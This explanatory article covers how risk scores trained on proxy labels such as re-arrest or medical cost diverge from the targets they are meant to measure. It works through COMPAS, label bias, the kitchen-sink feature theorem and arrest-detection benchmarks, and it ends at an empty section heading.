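# How algorithmic risk scores diverge from what they are meant to measure, and how to audit them

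## What a risk score predicts and what it is meant to predict

A risk score is a number, computed from data about a person, place or claim, that estimates how likely some outcome is. Judges in the United States consult risk scores when deciding whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail or at home. Hospitals use them to choose patients for extra care, and public agencies use them to sort reports of child abuse and to look for fraud in benefit claims. More than 60 percent of Americans lived in a jurisdiction that used risk scores in criminal cases, according to a 2019 count cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

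An analyst builds a risk score from past cases with recorded outcomes, such as an arrest, a medical bill or an error on a claim form. The judge, doctor or caseworker who reads the score usually cares about something else, such as crime, illness or fraud, which often isn't recorded at all. A score can therefore predict the recorded outcome well but be a poor guide to the crime, illness or fraud itself. The usual tests of accuracy and fairness will miss the difference because they also rely on recorded outcomes.

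### Building a score

*Measures of Fairness for New York City’s Supervised Release Risk Assessment Tool* (Lum and Shah, 2019) describes, for example, how one such tool was developed. Supervised release lets a defendant stay out of jail before trial under certain conditions. In 2014 the Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice asked the Criminal Justice Agency, a non-profit organisation, for a tool to screen people for the programme. The agency used data on people whom police had arrested in the first half of 2009 and whose cases had ended, or led to a warrant, by the middle of 2011. For each person it had input features (demographic details and criminal history) and a record of the outcome the Mayor's Office had chosen, which was whether police arrested the person again for a felony before the case closed.

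Analysts then fitted a statistical model, choosing the weights on the features that best reproduced the recorded outcomes. They adjusted the result by hand to reflect the views of the Mayor's Office. The finished tool adds up each new defendant's points and assigns a category from low to high risk. Defendants in the highest category cannot enter the programme.

In notation adapted from Liu and colleagues, X stands for the features and Y for the outcome that matters, with Y = 1 if it happens. The user of the score wants the true risk, R(X) = P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of that outcome among people with those features. The analyst has only a recorded stand-in, Ỹ, and so estimates P(Ỹ = 1 | X). Fitting the model does not correct for differences between Ỹ and Y. An agency sets a threshold t and acts on everyone whose estimated risk exceeds it.

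The target, Y, is the quantity that users want the score to predict. The proxy, Ỹ, is the recorded outcome used in its place. The label is the proxy's recorded value for one case. The decision is what an official does after receiving the score.

| Field | Target | Proxy | Label for one case | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | Offending | Re-arrest | New arrest on file: yes or no | Release, supervise or detain |
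| Extra medical care | Health need | Cost of care | Dollars billed in a year | Offer a place or not |
| Benefit claims | Fraud | Incorrect claim | Error on file: yes or no | Pay or investigate |
| Child protection | Abuse | Removal from home | Removal on file: yes or no | Send an investigator or not |

The gap is different in each row. Police never learn of many crimes, and they sometimes arrest people who did nothing. The cost of a patient's care depends on how easily they can get care as well as on how ill they are. A claimant can fill in a form wrongly without meaning to deceive anyone. Removal from home is a decision by officials, so a score trained on an agency's past removals partly predicts the agency's own behaviour.

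### Calibration, AUC and the false positive rate

Suppose a court scores 100 defendants, waits two years and counts new arrests.

| Score | People | New arrest | No new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 60 percent | 50 | 30 | 20 |

A score is calibrated to an outcome when it matches how often that outcome occurs among the people who receive that score. Ten in 50 is 20 percent and 30 in 50 is 60 percent, so this score is perfectly calibrated to re-arrest.

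The false positive rate needs a threshold. If the court treats everyone at 60 percent as high risk, it flags 20 of the 60 people who had no new arrest, which gives a false positive rate of 33 percent. (The false negative rate covers the opposite mistake: 10 of the 40 people with a new arrest had the low score, or 25 percent.)

AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, counting a tie as half. The table contains 40 × 60 = 2,400 such pairs. The person with the new arrest has the higher score in 1,200 pairs, the same score in 1,000 and the lower score in 200, so the AUC is (1,200 + 500) / 2,400, or about 0.71. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The New York tool had an AUC of about 0.67, which Lum and Shah describe as similar to that of many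 other tools of its kind.

Suppose everyone with a new arrest did commit a crime, but ten of the low scorers without one also did, and the court does not know because they were never caught. Low scorers then offend at a rate of 40 percent, twice the rate their score predicts. Measured against offending, the false positive rate becomes 20 in 50, or 40 percent, and the AUC drops to 0.60. The court's own figures do not change. The score is calibrated to the proxy, arrest, but not to the target, offending, and more checking against arrest records would never reveal this.

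### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known dispute over a risk score relied on arrest records throughout. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool from Northpointe, rates defendants from 1 to 10. For *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the newsroom ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges over the next two years.

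ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that 805 of 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest had received a medium or high score, a false positive rate of 45 percent. The rate for white defendants was 23 percent (349 of 1,488). Among defendants who did have a new arrest, 48 percent of white defendants had received a low score, compared with 28 percent of Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

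Northpointe replied that a high score meant the same thing for both groups. ProPublica's table partly supports this, since 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants with a medium or high score had a new arrest. Both sides' calculations were roughly right. In these data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants had a new arrest, and such a difference is enough to produce the conflict. If the imaginary court had a second group of 100 people, of whom only 20 scored 60 percent, calibration would still be perfect if 12 of those 20 and 16 of the other 80 had a new arrest. But the false positive rate would be 11 percent (8 of the 72 people with no new arrest), compared with 33 percent in the first group. Later proofs, as Lum and Shah recount, showed that an imperfect score cannot meet both sides' standards when groups differ in their rate of re-arrest.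 Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, interpret the dispute as one about values, in which each side had a different idea of fairness and the mathematics made that hard for outsiders to see.

ProPublica's data were also flawed because they covered different follow-up periods for people with and without a new arrest. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) list this among several problems with the dataset in *It's COMPASlicated*. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports a two-year rearrest rate of 36.2 percent after a correction, down from 45.1 percent. The correction also changes the share of high scorers with a new arrest but has little effect on the false positive rates.

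Northpointe and ProPublica both judged COMPAS against re-arrest. Northpointe's 2009 validation study counted fingerprintable arrests that led to a charge and a filing. ProPublica counted new arrests within two years, basing that choice on a company guide that describes the score as predicting a new "offense". Arrests and offenses are easily confused. In its answer to Northpointe's rebuttal, ProPublica describes finding out how many people "were arrested again" and in the next sentence reports, from the same data, how many "went on to commit new crimes". A false positive in this dispute is a person with a higher score and no new arrest, who may or may not have committed a new crime.

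In a hypothetical from Lum and Shah, half of Black defendants and half of white defendants commit a serious crime before trial, but police re-arrest all of the Black offenders and only half of the white ones. A tool that predicts re-arrest perfectly would then flag half of the Black defendants and a quarter of the white defendants. Because it makes no errors in predicting re-arrest, its false positive rate is zero for both groups and it is perfectly calibrated, so it would pass both ProPublica's test and Northpointe's. It would still mark Black defendants as future offenders at twice the rate of white defendants, even though both groups offend at the same rate.

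### The dark figure of crime

Criminologists worried about crime missing from the statistics, which they call the "dark figure", long before anyone audited algorithms. *On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime* (Biderman and Reiss, 1967) describes a long argument between "realists", who wanted data to capture as much real crime as possible, and "institutionalists", who held that crime has a valid meaning only through society's organised response to it. Biderman and Reiss challenge both sides. They conclude that all crime statistics, including surveys, consist of events that some institution has defined and processed, and that users of any new source should ask which events it selects.

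The dark figure of unrecorded crime is large. Almost half of violent victimizations in the United States were reported to police in 2024, by victims or others, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*, which uses a national survey of people's experiences as victims of crime. The share was 73 percent for robbery, 40 percent for simple assault and 24 percent for rape or sexual assault. Not every report leads to an arrest. The detection rate, the share of true target events that are recorded, is therefore well below one for many crimes and varies widely between them. Bias depends on whether the rate also varies between groups of people, and most research testing for algorithmic bias in effect assumes that it does not, according to Neil and Zanger-Tishler's *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment* (2024).

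### Choosing a label is a decision about measurement

Jacobs and Wallach treat the gap between what a score predicts and what it is meant to predict as a measurement problem. A ruler can measure a person's height, at least approximately, but no instrument can directly measure socioeconomic status, a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. These are constructs, abstractions that researchers have to infer from things they can observe, and every such inference assumes something about how the two are related. Someone who uses income to measure socioeconomic status assumes, perhaps without noticing, that a wealthy artist with no salary has low status.

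Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to capture. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, a few of which explain why routine testing of risk scores is inadequate. Content validity concerns whether the measure covers the whole concept and nothing else. Arrest fails both requirements as a measure of crime, because it omits crimes that led to no arrest and includes false arrests. Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same concept, but this agreement means little unless someone has validated those other measures. Two scores built on arrest data will tend to agree, which is not evidence that either one measures crime. A measure has predictive validity if it predicts related facts that were not used to build it. Machine-learning developers usually run only a weaker test, checking how well the model predicts the same label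 in cases held back from training.

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, explain that that weaker test is flawed because the held-back cases got their labels from the same process as the training cases. If that process is faulty, "there is simply no way to know when the model is making mistakes". They also looked at how people choose labels. An employer wants "good" sales staff but cannot measure "good", so it settles for predicting sales figures, which is a different question. From six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team, they concluded that people negotiate such choices during a project, seldom with explicit ethical considerations in mind.

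Cost is not a measure of illness, but Liu and colleagues give an explanation that seems right for why people choose to predict it. They point out that the choice may look naive to a machine-learning researcher but follows naturally from the way hospitals produce data, most of which exists to support billing.

### Label bias and its neighbours

Label bias is error in the label that differs systematically between kinds of people. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of heights reported on dating websites. Men and women both exaggerate, but men do so more often and by more, so collecting more profiles would make estimates more precise without correcting the bias. Bao and colleagues find label bias in a second outcome that pretrial tools predict, failure to appear in court. Courts worry about defendants who flee, but the record also includes people who missed a hearing because of work, scheduling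 or transport, and those difficulties correlate with race and class.

Other faults can produce similar disparities, and an auditor who confuses them with label bias will choose the wrong remedy. One is an unrepresentative sample. A county may buy a tool built on another county's cases, or keep using one that predates a bail reform. New local data would help with this problem but not with label bias, because the new labels would contain the same error. Outcomes can also be missing. In the New York data, only 47,370 of the 92,004 cases involved release before trial, and nobody knows what the other defendants would have done if released.

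Some inputs stand in for race. COMPAS includes a question about whether there is much crime in the defendant's neighbourhood, and most tools count past arrests. Here the fault is in the input features, X, and an analyst can remove such an input. But the label stays the same, so the model will still weight the remaining features by how well they predict who gets caught.

How an auditor can address label bias depends largely on whether anyone could observe the target. Liu and colleagues separate targets that are unobservable in principle, such as true criminal behaviour, from those that could be measured with enough resources, such as a patient's detailed health needs. An outcome-based audit compares people with the same score on an outcome closer to the target, as researchers did when they compared the actual health of patients whom a cost-based score had rated alike. If every available outcome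 is flawed, the auditor can test the score against several and see whether the finding holds across them. Sensitivity analysis estimates how much hidden error in the label would overturn a finding. A counterfactual audit estimates what would have happened if a decision, or an input to the score, had been different. A ground-truth check compares the score with evidence from outside the process that produced the training labels, such as investigations of randomly selected benefit claims.

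## How training on the proxy moves the score away from the target

A model trained on arrest records estimates how likely police are to arrest someone. To compare that with how likely the person is to offend, let B stand for an offence, A for an arrest and x for the person's features. Police arrest some of the people who offend and a few who do not, so

P(A | x) = d(x) P(B | x) + f(x) (1 − P(B | x)).

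Here d(x) is the detection rate for offenders with features x, and f(x) is the share of non-offenders with those features whom police mistakenly arrest. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove a general version of this formula for any yes-or-no label that is sometimes wrong, so it also applies outside policing. For instance, doctors can only record the illnesses they find, and *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) treats unequal testing of patient groups as a source of label bias.

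### Equal and unequal detection

If d and f are the same for everyone, the formula becomes P(A | x) = f + (d − f) P(B | x). If d also exceeds f, people who are more likely to offend are always more likely to be arrested, so the score ranks people correctly even though its values are wrong. Suppose police arrest half of all offenders and 2 percent of everyone else. People whose true risks are 10, 40 and 80 percent will then score 6.8, 21.2 and 40.4 percent.

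The wrong level still matters when an agency acts on scores above a threshold. A court that wants to detain people with more than a 50 percent chance of offending should set its threshold at 0.26 on this score. If it uses 0.5, it will detain nobody, because even a person certain to offend scores only 0.5. Anyone who knew d and f could correct the score by computing (P(A | x) − f) / (d − f), but arrest records contain neither number.

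If d and f vary with x, the ranking can also be wrong. Menon and colleagues give conditions under which it stays correct. Roughly, the chance of a wrong label must depend only on a person's true risk and be highest when that risk is close to 50 percent. The rate of missed offences must also not grow relative to the rate of mistaken arrests as risk rises. These conditions suit human annotators, who make most of their mistakes on ambiguous cases, but they suit policing badly because police would have to catch equally risky people at equal rates wherever they lived.

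Take two districts of 1,000 people each, where 20 percent of people offend. Police catch half of the offenders in one district and a quarter in the other, and never arrest anyone by mistake. A model that knows only the district learns these scores:

| District | Offenders | Detection rate | Arrests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed | 200 | 50 percent | 100 | 0.10 |
| Lightly policed | 200 | 25 percent | 50 | 0.05 |

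The score rates people in the heavily policed district as twice as risky, although people in both districts offend at the same rate. District appears to be a mildly useful predictor when the score is checked against arrests, where its AUC is 0.59, but the AUC for offending is exactly 0.5, no better than random.

If the model also uses features such as age, scores vary within each district. A person in the heavily policed district who scores 0.10 has a 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20 probability of offending. A person in the lightly policed district with the same score has a probability of 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.40. A judge who saw only the scores would treat them alike, even though the second person is twice as likely to offend. In each district, police will still arrest one in ten of the people who score 0.10. The score is perfectly calibrated to arrest, so an auditor who checked its calibration district by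 district would find nothing wrong.

### More data

Collecting more arrest records does not correct the bias. With 1,000 people in the heavily policed district, the estimate of 0.10 has a standard error of about 0.009. With 100,000 people, the standard error falls to about 0.0009, but the estimate is still half the true rate of offending.

More data can even widen the gaps in a model's performance between groups when an algorithm decides which data to collect. In *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022) used census records labelled by whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They supposed that the real target was something that income reflects unfairly, such as the pay a person's skills deserve, and simulated it by changing enough women's labels to give women and men the same share of positive labels. An algorithm then started with ten labelled people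 and chose more to label, up to a limit of 200, partly to reduce the gap between women and men in the true positive rate, the share of people with the positive label whom the model correctly identifies. Measured against recorded income, that gap narrowed slightly and the gap in accuracy also shrank, but both gaps grew when measured against the simulated target. The model also appeared to be less accurate for men when judged by the recorded labels, although it was less accurate for women in predicting the simulated target.

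Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 1,471 tweets that crowd workers had labelled as offensive or not. They deliberately created a worst case by using, for each tweet, the label from the worker with the largest bias against African American English. Neither experiment shows how often this happens in practice, but both are good evidence that a fairness gap measured on biased labels can move in the opposite direction to the real one.

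### Random and systematic error

In the example, the model ranks people incorrectly because district is one of its features. Without that feature, it would give everyone a score of 0.075, since police arrest 150 of the 2,000 people. That score is much too low, but equally so for both districts. The ranking depends on the average detection rate among people with the same feature values. Systematic error in the labels therefore distorts the ranking most when the features predict whose labels are wrong.

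Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested this on seven datasets. In the training data they changed some of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, then tested the models on unaltered labels. They also measured how well a separate model could guess a person's group from the other features. The gaps below are differences between groups in the true positive rate, counting the favourable label as the positive one. (In the X-ray data, "favourable" means that the patient has a condition and should get attention.)

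| Data and group | AUC for guessing the group | Gap with original labels | Gap with 20 percent changed | Gap with all changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, gender | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Census income, gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Employment, race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The gap between the groups grew a lot where the features predicted group membership and little where they did not. A small gap doesn't prove that a model is accurate, though. In the COMPAS and employment data, the true positive rate fell for both groups, because the features did not distinguish them well enough to keep the error confined to one group. The original COMPAS labels are also re-arrest records, which may already contain errors, so the test measures only the effect of the error that the researchers added.

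*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes a similar experiment on medical images, in which the researchers mislabelled a quarter of one group's positive cases as negative. Accuracy, measured against the correct labels, fell significantly only if a model could identify the group with an AUC of at least 0.9. Below that level, the mislabelled group benefited from what the model had learned from everyone else's correct labels.

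Ceccon and colleagues also found that adding more people from a disadvantaged group to the training data helps less than is often assumed. When 20 percent of the group's favourable labels were changed, leaving the group out of the data produced a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons. Most of those differences were no larger than the variation between runs, so the safest conclusion is that adding people with biased labels did little to reduce the gap.

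In these experiments the researchers created the error themselves, whereas *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) compares two real labels for diabetes, a recorded diagnosis and a blood test. The paper trains the same kind of model on each label and uses each model to choose 10 percent of participants for testing. The model trained on diagnoses selected 32 percent of the non-white participants who had diabetes but no recorded diagnosis, while the model trained on blood tests selected 89 percent. Among white participants with undiagnosed diabetes, the percentage was the same for both models.

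Most of the improvement came from testing more people. The model trained on blood tests selected 74 percent of the non-white participants who had no diagnosis, while the other model selected 26 percent. In both cases, about 3 percent of those selected had diabetes. So the new label corrected an error in the model's estimate of how common undiagnosed diabetes was among non-white participants as a group, but it did not make the model noticeably better at telling which of them had it. The error was the same kind as the one between the two districts.

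### When an extra feature makes the score worse

If features can carry label bias into a score, leaving some of them out might improve it. This goes against the usual advice in machine learning, which is to include every available feature (the "kitchen sink") and rely on training to give the useless ones little weight. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) work out when this advice fails.

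The two districts can illustrate their argument if the model's inputs also include whether police arrested each person in an earlier period. Suppose that 20 percent of people offended in that period too, and that each district's detection rate was the same as it is now. Suppose also that 60 percent of past offenders and 10 percent of everyone else now offend, and that where people live has no effect on their behaviour.

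| Past arrest | District | People | Will offend | Score with district | Score without district |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Heavily policed | 900 | 15.6 percent | 0.078 | 0.061 |
| No | Lightly policed | 950 | 17.9 percent | 0.045 | 0.061 |
| Yes | Heavily policed | 100 | 60 percent | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Yes | Lightly policed | 50 | 60 percent | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Among people with no past arrest, those in the lightly policed district are more likely to offend, because police there miss three quarters of offenders and a clean record is weaker evidence of good behaviour. But a score that includes the district rates them as lower risk, because police are less likely to catch them if they offend. Adding the district raises the AUC against arrest from 0.59 to 0.65 and lowers the AUC against offending from 0.59 to 0.58. An analyst with only arrest records would see only the improvement and keep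 the district in the score.

Past arrests depend on both behaviour and policing, which makes them what statisticians call a collider. Among people with the same number of past arrests, those who were policed more heavily tend to have offended less, because it took fewer offences to build up the same record. In this comparison, heavier policing predicts less future offending but more future arrests, and the model learns only the relationship with arrests.

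### The theorem

Let X be the features already in the model and Z the ones that the analyst might add. The simple score is E[A | X], the average value of the proxy among people with features X, and the complex score is E[A | X, Z]. Measure each score's error as its mean squared distance from the target, B. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that

error of complex score − error of simple score = G − 2C.

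G is E[Var(A | X)] − E[Var(A | X, Z)], the amount by which adding Z reduces the squared error in predicting the proxy. It is never negative. C is the average covariance between the complex score and the target among people with the same X. It is positive if people whose scores rise when the analyst adds Z tend to have more of the target. The identity holds for any proxy and target with finite variance.

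G measures an improvement, but it also measures how much Z moves people's scores. It counts against the complex score because moving scores adds error unless they move towards the target. The complex score is better only if C is more than half of G. If C is zero or negative, the simple score is better unless the two scores are identical.

A corollary gives a simpler test for a single feature that enters the complex score linearly, as a constant times Z. The test compares the feature's average covariance with the proxy and with the target among people with the same X. If the two have opposite signs, or the covariance with the target is zero, the analyst should leave the feature out. This condition is sufficient for exclusion but not necessary. The identity implies that a feature in a linear score helps only if its covariance with the target has the same sign as its covariance with the proxy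 and is more than half as large. A feature that is weakly informative about offending can therefore still make the score worse.

A supplement to Zanger-Tishler (2024) works through a model in which all variables have mean 0 and variance 1. Policing affects arrest with strength α, behaviour affects arrest with strength γ, and δ links past and future behaviour. If policing is unrelated to behaviour, its covariance with future behaviour among people with the same past arrests is −αγδ, which is negative. Its covariance with future arrest is never negative, so the corollary applies and the neighbourhood should be left out. The main paper's simulation sets all three strengths to 0.4. With those values, the identity implies that including the neighbourhood would help only once the correlation between policing and behaviour reached almost 0.4.

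None of this applies if the error in the proxy is random, meaning that the proxy equals the target plus noise independent of all the features. In that case, more features never increase the expected error. The same is true of arrests when d and f are constant. The complex score then moves people in the right direction but not far enough, and G − 2C cannot be positive.

### Arrest records and health costs

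Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the argument on 25,918 felony cases from a large US county between 2013 and 2019. They trained a simple model on age and number of past arrests, and a complex one that also included whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Both models predicted real re-arrests. Because nobody knows who reoffended, the researchers simulated reoffending by giving each person a probability of offending that depended on age, past arrests and the area. They varied the area's effect, ρ, from −2 to 2.

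The simple model had the higher AUC against the invented offences whenever ρ was negative, and the complex model did once ρ was positive enough. These results show what follows from each assumption about ρ, but not which assumption is right. The collider argument gives a reason to expect a negative ρ if neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour. If police concentrate on areas where people do offend more, ρ could be positive and the area would belong in the model.

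The health care data, released from the health-cost audit with synthetic values that approximate the real ones, included the target as well as the proxy. The complex model predicted future medical costs from 150 predictors, including demographics and past costs. The simple model used only the 128 that described current health. Both models then ranked patients for a care programme and were compared on how many of the patients they enrolled had at least three chronic conditions in the following year. The simple model found more of these high-need patients at every programme size and also enrolled more Black patients. This is stronger evidence than the felony simulation because it doesn't depend on an invented outcome, although it comes from a single dataset.

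Auditors usually can't make that comparison. They can calculate the covariance between a feature and the proxy from the records, but the covariance between the feature and the target depends on an outcome that nobody recorded. They have to infer its sign from assumptions about how people offend and how police catch them. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the target for a small sample if possible, even one too small to train a model. Otherwise, an analyst can do what they did and simulate a range of plausible relationships to see whether the choice of features changes. They advise particular caution with features that have no obvious direct bearing on the risk.

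### Choosing features with a rubric

That advice is hard to follow when the input is text, because a model can pick up thousands of unnamed signals. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied this problem using 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20. The researchers treated these scores as the truth, then created biased labels by adding b points on average to men's scores and subtracting b from women's, with b ranging from 0 to 2.5.

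They measured a model's bias by rewriting each application to look as if it came from a man and then from a woman, and taking the average difference between the model's two predictions. If the error in the labels depends only on gender, the bias of an ideal model trained on them is

bias with true labels + (average error for men − average error for women) × S.

S is the average change in the estimated probability that an applicant is male when the application switches from its female version to its male one. If the model's inputs contain no information about gender, S is 0 and the model can't pass on the error. If they reveal gender perfectly, S is 1 and the model passes on the full difference of 2b.

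The first test used standard text embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a document. The embeddings excluded explicit demographic information, but another model could still predict gender from them with an AUC of 99.6 percent, and S was 0.91. With b at 2.5, the injected error should therefore add about 4.5 points to the difference between the male and female versions of an application. The measured bias followed the formula closely. When the model admitted the top 20 percent of applicants, the share of women fell almost to zero at the largest b, and the average true score of the admitted class also fell.

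The model was also biased against men by about 0.64 points when b was zero, though the estimate was imprecise. The researchers think the embeddings omitted some relevant qualities that correlate with gender, so the model used gender in their place. An auditor who found such a gap in a real system could easily mistake it for label bias. Isley and colleagues note that missing information about applicants could also explain why an Amazon hiring tool reportedly penalised CVs containing the word "women's", which most people blamed on biased hiring records.

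As a remedy, they propose starting with features that experts consider relevant, instead of trying to remove gender from everything else. They worked with admissions staff to write a rubric of 396 items, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of a recommendation, and had a language model score every application on each item. Gender was much harder to predict from the rubric scores, with an AUC of 61.7 percent. Removing names, pronouns and other explicit signs of gender from the documents was less effective, because a model could still predict gender from embeddings of the edited text with an AUC of 81.3 percent.

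Models trained on the rubric showed almost no bias at any value of b. They admitted classes with better gender balance and higher true scores than models using the original embeddings or several standard corrections. Adding the embeddings to the rubric made the models better at predicting the biased labels but worse at predicting the true scores, which is consistent with the kitchen-sink theorem. Adding more rubric features did help, and models given only random subsets of them admitted weaker classes.

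The test somewhat favoured the rubric, because the rubric drew on the same scoring guide that the officers had used to produce the "true" scores. A second test avoided this problem by using the first-year grades of students who enrolled in 2024. The rubric models again chose students with better results than the embedding models did. However, both tests covered only one programme and used errors that the researchers had designed.

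A more serious limitation appeared in a further experiment, where the researchers added points for applicants who had majored in economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men, and subtracted points from everyone else. The rubric models still had almost no measured gender bias. But the admitted classes got worse as the researchers increased this advantage, and eventually had lower true scores than classes chosen with ordinary embeddings. The rubric included the applicant's major, so the models learned to give it too much weight. A rubric for criminal risk would have the same problem with past arrests, which most experts would consider relevant but which depend on where police were looking.

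## How enforcement history shapes arrest records

An arrest reaches a data set through a series of steps, and the offender controls only the first. Someone commits an offence. A victim or bystander reports it, or an officer sees it happen. Police respond, identify a suspect and make an arrest. A clerk records the arrest, and an analyst later links the record to one of the people in the training data. The formula in the previous section treated the detection rate as a single number for each kind of person, but it is a product of several chances:

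detection rate = chance that police learn of the offence × chance that they then arrest the offender × chance that the arrest reaches the analyst's data.

### From offence to record

Police learn of many assaults and robberies because a victim calls them. Whether the victim calls depends on the crime, trust in the police and fear of retaliation. The people involved in a drug sale have no reason to call, so police have to find sales through surveillance, neighbours' complaints or undercover purchases. Their chance of learning about a sale therefore depends on where commanders send officers and which drugs they tell them to look for.

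Police often know about an offence but don't make an arrest. Officers who answer a call about street dealing may find that everyone has left. Victims can name an attacker they know, but often can't name a stranger. Some places require officers to make an arrest in domestic violence cases, while others let them decide.

Even when police make an arrest, the analyst's data may not include it. If someone released in one state is arrested in another, and the analyst has records only from the first, the label will be "no re-arrest". Labels also depend on which arrests count. In Northpointe's validation of COMPAS, an arrest counted only if it led to a charge, so the labels depended on prosecutors as well as police.

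Two sources give rough figures for the first two steps for violent crime. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' victim survey for 2024 gives the share of crimes that someone reported to police. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) gives the share of crimes known to police that end in an arrest, using data from 16 states from 2007 to 2016. The data come from the National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS), in which police agencies send the FBI details of each crime they know about, whether or not they arrest anyone.

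| Offence | Reported to police | Known offences that led to an arrest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 73 percent | 24 percent | 18 percent |
| Simple assault | 40 percent | 50 percent | 20 percent |
| Rape | 24 percent | 24 percent | 6 percent |

The products are rough because the two columns come from different years and places, and the survey's category for rape also includes other sexual assaults. Still, they show that reporting or clearance rates alone can mislead. Victims report robbery far more often than simple assault, but police solve it less often, so the two crimes end up with similar detection rates. Rape has low reporting and clearance rates. On a score trained on arrests, a person likely to commit another rape would therefore look about a third as risky as someone equally likely to commit another robbery. Fogliato and colleagues warn that such a score could lead judges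 to treat sex offenders more leniently than their actual risk warrants.

### Drug sales in Seattle

To find out whether detection differs between groups, a researcher needs a benchmark, meaning an estimate of who commits the offence that does not come from arrest records. For two groups, A and B,

detection rate of A / detection rate of B = (arrests of A / arrests of B) / (offences by A / offences by B).

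The benchmark needs to supply only the ratio of offences between the groups, so it can be used even though nobody knows how many drug sales take place in a city.

In *Race and Drug Law Enforcement in Seattle*, Beckett (2004) made this comparison for people who deliver heroin, cocaine, methamphetamine or ecstasy. A public defenders' organisation commissioned the report for a court case. She coded 2,146 arrests from January 1999 to April 2001 that resulted from deliberate drug operations, such as undercover purchases. Of the people arrested, 64 percent were Black, 18 percent were white and 14 percent were Latino. Black people made up about 8 percent of the city's population.

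Her main benchmark was a survey at Seattle's needle exchanges, where drug users swap used needles for clean ones. Over two weeks in April 2002, surveyors asked clients which drugs they had obtained and the race of the person who had supplied them. The 553 usable responses described 909 deliveries. Suppliers were Black in 35 of 464 heroin deliveries and white in 256. Among the 356 people whom police arrested for delivering heroin, 57 were Black and 160 were white. By the formula above, the detection rate for Black heroin suppliers was (57 / 160) / (35 / 256), or about 2.6 times the rate for white suppliers. (Beckett gives the figure as 2.8.)

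But heroin accounted for only 17 percent of the arrests, and crack cocaine for 74 percent. Of those arrested for crack alone, 79 percent were Black. Beckett estimated that crack was involved in about a third of Seattle's outdoor sales of these drugs, and heroin in another third. If police had divided their arrests in those proportions, with the same racial mix for each drug, the Black share of arrests would have fallen from 64 percent to about 36 percent. So police decisions about which drug to pursue seem to explain more of the disparity than unequal treatment of people selling the same drug.

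In *Race, Drugs, and Policing*, Beckett, Nyrop and Pfingst (2006) attributed the disparity to police focusing on crack, prioritizing outdoor markets and concentrating officers in racially mixed areas. They found that neither crime rates nor residents' complaints explained these choices.

The survey is an imperfect benchmark. Only 47 percent of the clients approached took part, although adjusting for the race of those who refused barely changed the heroin figures. People who inject drugs may buy from different suppliers than people who don't. The survey is weakest on crack, the most important drug, because respondents described only 32 crack deliveries. Suppliers were Black in 47 percent of these and white in 41 percent, but Beckett leaves open whether the arrests reflected the racial makeup of the crack trade.

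Comparing arrests with emergency calls gives a different result. From 2004 to 2007, nearly 65 percent of the suspects whom Seattle callers described in emergency calls about drugs were Black, compared with 53 percent of the people whom police arrested for drug offences. By that standard, police arrested fewer Black people than one would expect. The periods and offences differ from those in the earlier research, and so does what the benchmarks measure. Emergency calls show which drug activity the public noticed and reported, so they can test how police responded to reports but not whether people report some groups more readily than others. Buyers' accounts include sales that nobody reported. Because a risk score is supposed to predict offending, buyers' accounts are the more relevant comparison, even though the available survey is weak.

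*Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US* (2022) compares police records with people's reports of their own marijuana use, and finds that differences in the number of days of use do not explain the racial gap in arrests. The gap shrinks when the benchmark is the number of days on which people bought marijuana in public, because Black respondents reported doing so more often, and public purchases are easier for police to see. An analyst would therefore find arrest records heavily biased for predicting marijuana use, but less so for predicting public purchases.

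### Speeding measured by phones

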